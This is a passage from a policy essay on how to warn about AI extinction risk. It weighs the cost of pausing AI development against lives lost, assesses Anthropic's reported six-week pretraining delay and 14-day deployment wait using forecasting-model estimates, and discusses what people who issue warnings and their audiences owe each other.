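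A government that adopted only measures with side benefits would not have built Fudai's floodgate, which had no other use and saved the village. Such measures also tend to address dangers people already know. Better passwords would reduce hacking but do little against a superintelligence that tried to take over, if one is possible. Measures with side benefits are a good place to start because people who disagree about extinction can agree on them, but they can't replace an argument about the more expensive measures.

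### The price of delay

Officials in 1976 presented mass vaccination as a choice between wasting money and losing lives, which left out the possibility that the vaccine might hurt people. Campaigners for slower AI development could similarly overlook the harm a delay might do. In his September essay, Amodei recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a delay.

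About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths and a pause postponed it by a year, at a cost of 30 million lives. Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive, so the pause would have to reduce its probability by at least:

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.37 percentage points

That is nearly all of the superforecasters' estimate, so someone who accepts their figure should oppose the pause unless it would remove almost all the risk. Someone who accepts Nanda's 10% should support it even if it removed only a twenty-fifth of the risk. The assumption about cures favors AI, and the calculation ignores smaller catastrophes and future generations, both of which strengthen the case for delay. The calculation also shows why the estimates matter far more for a pause than for better passwords.

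Stating what preparation would cost gives opponents a number to object to. Even the cheap asteroid search stalled at first once it had a price. But people who hide the cost when they warn of a risk only delay the objection, and they lose trust when listeners work out the cost themselves.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Berg and his colleagues made their warning more believable by stopping their own experiments. But a sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, and Dorothy Martin's followers also made sacrifices for a prediction that proved false.

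On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical employees moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as alignment.

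Lifland compared these measures using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. The results are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
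| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

A six-week wait causes a delay of two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which the new model will use when training begins. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the same forecasting model, so its result is not independent confirmation.

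Postponing the danger therefore improves safety very little, but what people do in the meantime could improve it more. If 100 employees spent the six weeks on safety, they would do more than 11 person-years of work. Better protection against theft would be useful even if the forecasters are wrong about everything else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

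Whether the delay makes Anthropic more credible depends on how likely a company would be to announce a delay for show. If a worried company would announce one 60% of the time, and a company that only wanted good publicity would do so 30% of the time, an observer who began with even odds should become 67% confident that Anthropic was worried. If both kinds of company were equally likely to announce a delay, the observer should stay at even odds.

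Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but a sacrifice that coincides with such a rise won't persuade anyone who suspects it is marketing.

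Outsiders also can't easily verify Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, more broadly, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

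A third LessWrong reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes everyone less safe. But the head of every AI company can believe the same about his own staff. If they all slowed down together, the chance might be 90%, but no company would slow down by following this reasoning alone.

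On balance, the delay gained Anthropic a little credibility, mostly with people who already trusted it, and will make its work a little safer if the staff use the time well. Independent evaluators could add to that credibility by confirming what the company stopped doing and what it did instead. By Lifland's figures, the 14-day wait is the more valuable commitment, provided Anthropic keeps it when a rival is about to overtake.

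### When a warning is too polite

These lessons could make people who give warnings more respectable, but trying to stay respectable can delay a warning. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the world's recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Many colleagues thought he had gone too far, but the warming continued. If he had waited for their approval, he would have given a true warning later. But emissions kept rising after his testimony, so bluntness didn't bring the response he wanted.

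With AI, the greater risk may be that people ask for too little. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait he proposed in November would gain about four months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If so, Congress could pass Amodei's moderate law and be satisfied with it while most of the danger remained.

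The asteroid search also began with a modest request, which worked because a cheap survey could find most of the dangerous objects and there was no hurry. People who warn about AI and think neither condition holds for it shouldn't ask for less just to sound reasonable, but they can still support partial measures. Lifland endorses several of Amodei's proposals, which gives legislators something to vote for, and says in the same essay that they fall far short.

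### What warners and audiences owe each other

People who ask others to make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe should tell them its probability, roughly how it would happen and what they would have to give up to prevent it. The company insiders who called the extinction warnings vague had a fair complaint whenever the warnings left these out. People who issue warnings should also admit their mistakes as publicly as they made them, as Carl Sagan did about the smoke from Kuwait's oil fires.

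Audiences should respond to a serious warning by answering its argument, not by joking about the person who gives it. Not every warning needs a long hearing, and the American earthquake panel was right to dismiss most of the predictions it received. Anyone who accepts as reasonable a warning that something has a 3% chance of happening should still think the warning was reasonable if it doesn't happen. Audiences should also ask people who say there is nothing to worry about for their reasons.

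Legislators should also give some protection to people who warn of risks. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander says that refusing could have cost him $2 million. The public can't weigh a warning that an employee has been paid not to give. A law against such agreements would be worth having even if every warning about AI turned out to be wrong.
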